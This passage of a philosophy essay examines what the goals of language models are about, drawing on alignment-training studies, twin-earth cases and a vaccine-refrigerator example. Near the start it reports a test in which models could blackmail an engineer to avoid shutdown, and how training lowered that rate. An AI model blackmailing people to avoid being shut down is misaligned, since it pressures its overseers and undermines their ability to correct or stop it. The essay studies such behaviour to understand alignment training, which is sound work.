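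Descriptions can also instil better aims. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude on documents about its constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They expected that once a model had a detailed picture of Claude's character, later training on a few of its traits would be more likely to bring out the rest. Their tests included a fictional situation in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on the documents, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

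This is good evidence that a written description of values can change what a model does, but weaker evidence about what the resulting goal is about. The model learned from the documents by predicting their text, so some of the states that this training strengthened may have the function of predicting how texts portray Claude. Those states could still affect the model's behavior, because later training on conversations has it answer as Claude.

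Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this gap. One model behaved worse in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After the document training, models also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think". The name "Claude" may refer to the right thing in both the documents and the model's answers, but a chain of reference can give a model information about Claude's goals without making them the model's own. Similarly, a new night nurse could read that "the new night nurse checks the refrigerator", understand every word, and still have no goal of checking it because she doesn't realise that the sentence is about her.

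They also compared ways of teaching by example. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also reasoned about its values in its answers, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas themselves, worked as well and gave better results on a broader audit.

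This case closely resembles CoinRun. If all the examples come from similar scenes, a state that responds to the type of scene can receive the same reward as one that responds to dishonesty. Reasons refer to the more general property, and advice about other people's problems varies the scene. This may be why both helped, though Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

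A model trained on a document may acquire a goal that is less general than the document's wording. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. "Honesty" in a constitution refers to honesty everywhere. If a model trained on it is honest only in conversations, it might have a goal about honesty in general that fails to guide it elsewhere, or a goal that was only ever about honesty in conversations. A person who stops exercising on holiday can still have a general desire to exercise, and we would say she does if she regarded the lapse as a failure. One could look for similar evidence in the model, such as whether it corrects a dishonest log entry once somebody points it out.

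### Identical models on two planets

Language can give two systems different goals even when their training was the same. Suppose a clinic on Earth and a clinic on Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers is XYZ, each tell their system to "keep six bottles of water in the refrigerator". The bottles slow the warming of the vaccine refrigerator if the power fails. Developers on both planets left chemistry out of the training text, so the two texts are identical. They also started from the same weights and trained in the same order, so they ended up with the same model. On the causal-historical theory, the goal on Earth is about H2O and the goal on Twin Earth is about XYZ, even though both systems send the same messages at the same times.

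The difference in reference therefore cannot explain which characters either system writes. Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor for a time, have looked for a "narrow" content that such twins share, which picks out H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other. Narrow content could explain how a goal combines with new information. In Abel and Ho's example, someone who wants to avoid injury learns that stretching helps and starts to stretch. Likewise, both systems would order another bottle on reading that one had leaked. But narrow content is not a satisfaction condition, because which liquid would fulfil the goal also depends on which planet the system is on.

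On Abel and Ho's own account, a goal's meaning is a ranking of policies, so whether the twins' goals mean the same thing depends on what counts as a policy. They do if a policy is a rule for sending messages, since the twins rank those rules alike, but not if it is a rule for stocking H2O or XYZ.

Reference helps to explain what a system achieves, even in cases that don't involve a second planet. Suppose clinics in Leeds and Lagos run copies of one model, with the same instruction and, so far, identical logs. Each copy's goal is about the refrigerator in its own clinic. If the vials in Leeds survive a power cut, the explanation has to mention that a system was looking after that refrigerator, because an identical message in Lagos would have done nothing for them. Shea thinks the point of attributing content is to explain success and failure, and success involves particular things, such as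 the vials in Leeds.

Suppose somebody secretly moves the Earth system to the clinic on Twin Earth, where it asks for water and gets six bottles of XYZ. On the causal-historical theory, its goal is unfulfilled, at least at first, although the same bottles would have fulfilled the goal of the system it replaced. A teleosemanticist could disagree, because if training on Earth rewarded the system for stocking a liquid that warms slowly, and XYZ warms just as slowly, the goal may be about any such liquid. One could reply that H2O was what slowed the warming in training. The theories can therefore assign the goal different objects even when training scored the actual bottles and not reports of them.

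### Contents without a human word

Every goal discussed so far has had an object that people can name. But in their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be "partly or fully alien" to human concepts, because training puts a model under different pressures from those on a person.

Suppose a developer scored the refrigerator system on the temperature of the vials and on how seldom it disturbed the staff. Training might produce a state that becomes active when the vials are likely to warm by two degrees before anyone next walks past. No English word means this, but we can describe it in English, so the content is only partly alien. Fully alien content could not be described this way, so no one could give an example of it.

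Labeling such a state with the nearest human word can make correct activations look like mistakes. Suppose researchers label the state "vials too warm" and find that the vials were too warm on 900 of the 1,000 occasions when it was active. If the other 100 were all occasions when nobody was due for hours, and acting early on such occasions had earned points in training, then the state was doing what training selected it to do and the label was wrong.

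Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which states have content and help to predict what happens when researchers change them. Researchers could make progress on all of this without an exact English translation of a state's content. They might know when the state becomes active, which activations lower the system's score and what happens if they suppress it, but have only a rough English phrase for it.

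There is reason to expect something more familiar. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude partly because the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text it learned from. This is most plausible for goals that a model takes from sentences, and less plausible for states that automatic scoring has shaped and the model never puts into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

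*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* suggests a position in between. It proposes that language models may refer to things only derivatively, through human language, and that each connection to the world is a profile spread over many numbers. Profiles can overlap, and the model recovers the relevant one from context. A state's content could then come from human words but have different boundaries from any of them.

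Teleosemantics can give a goal an alien object, but the causal-historical theory cannot, since nobody has ever used a word for such an object. Suppose the system whose state is about the vaccines warming before anyone walks past also stores the sentence "Keep the vaccines cold". On most nights, the same actions serve both the state and the sentence. But if the vials reach 9 °C five minutes before a nurse is due, the goal in the sentence is already unfulfilled, while the state that guides the system is inactive.
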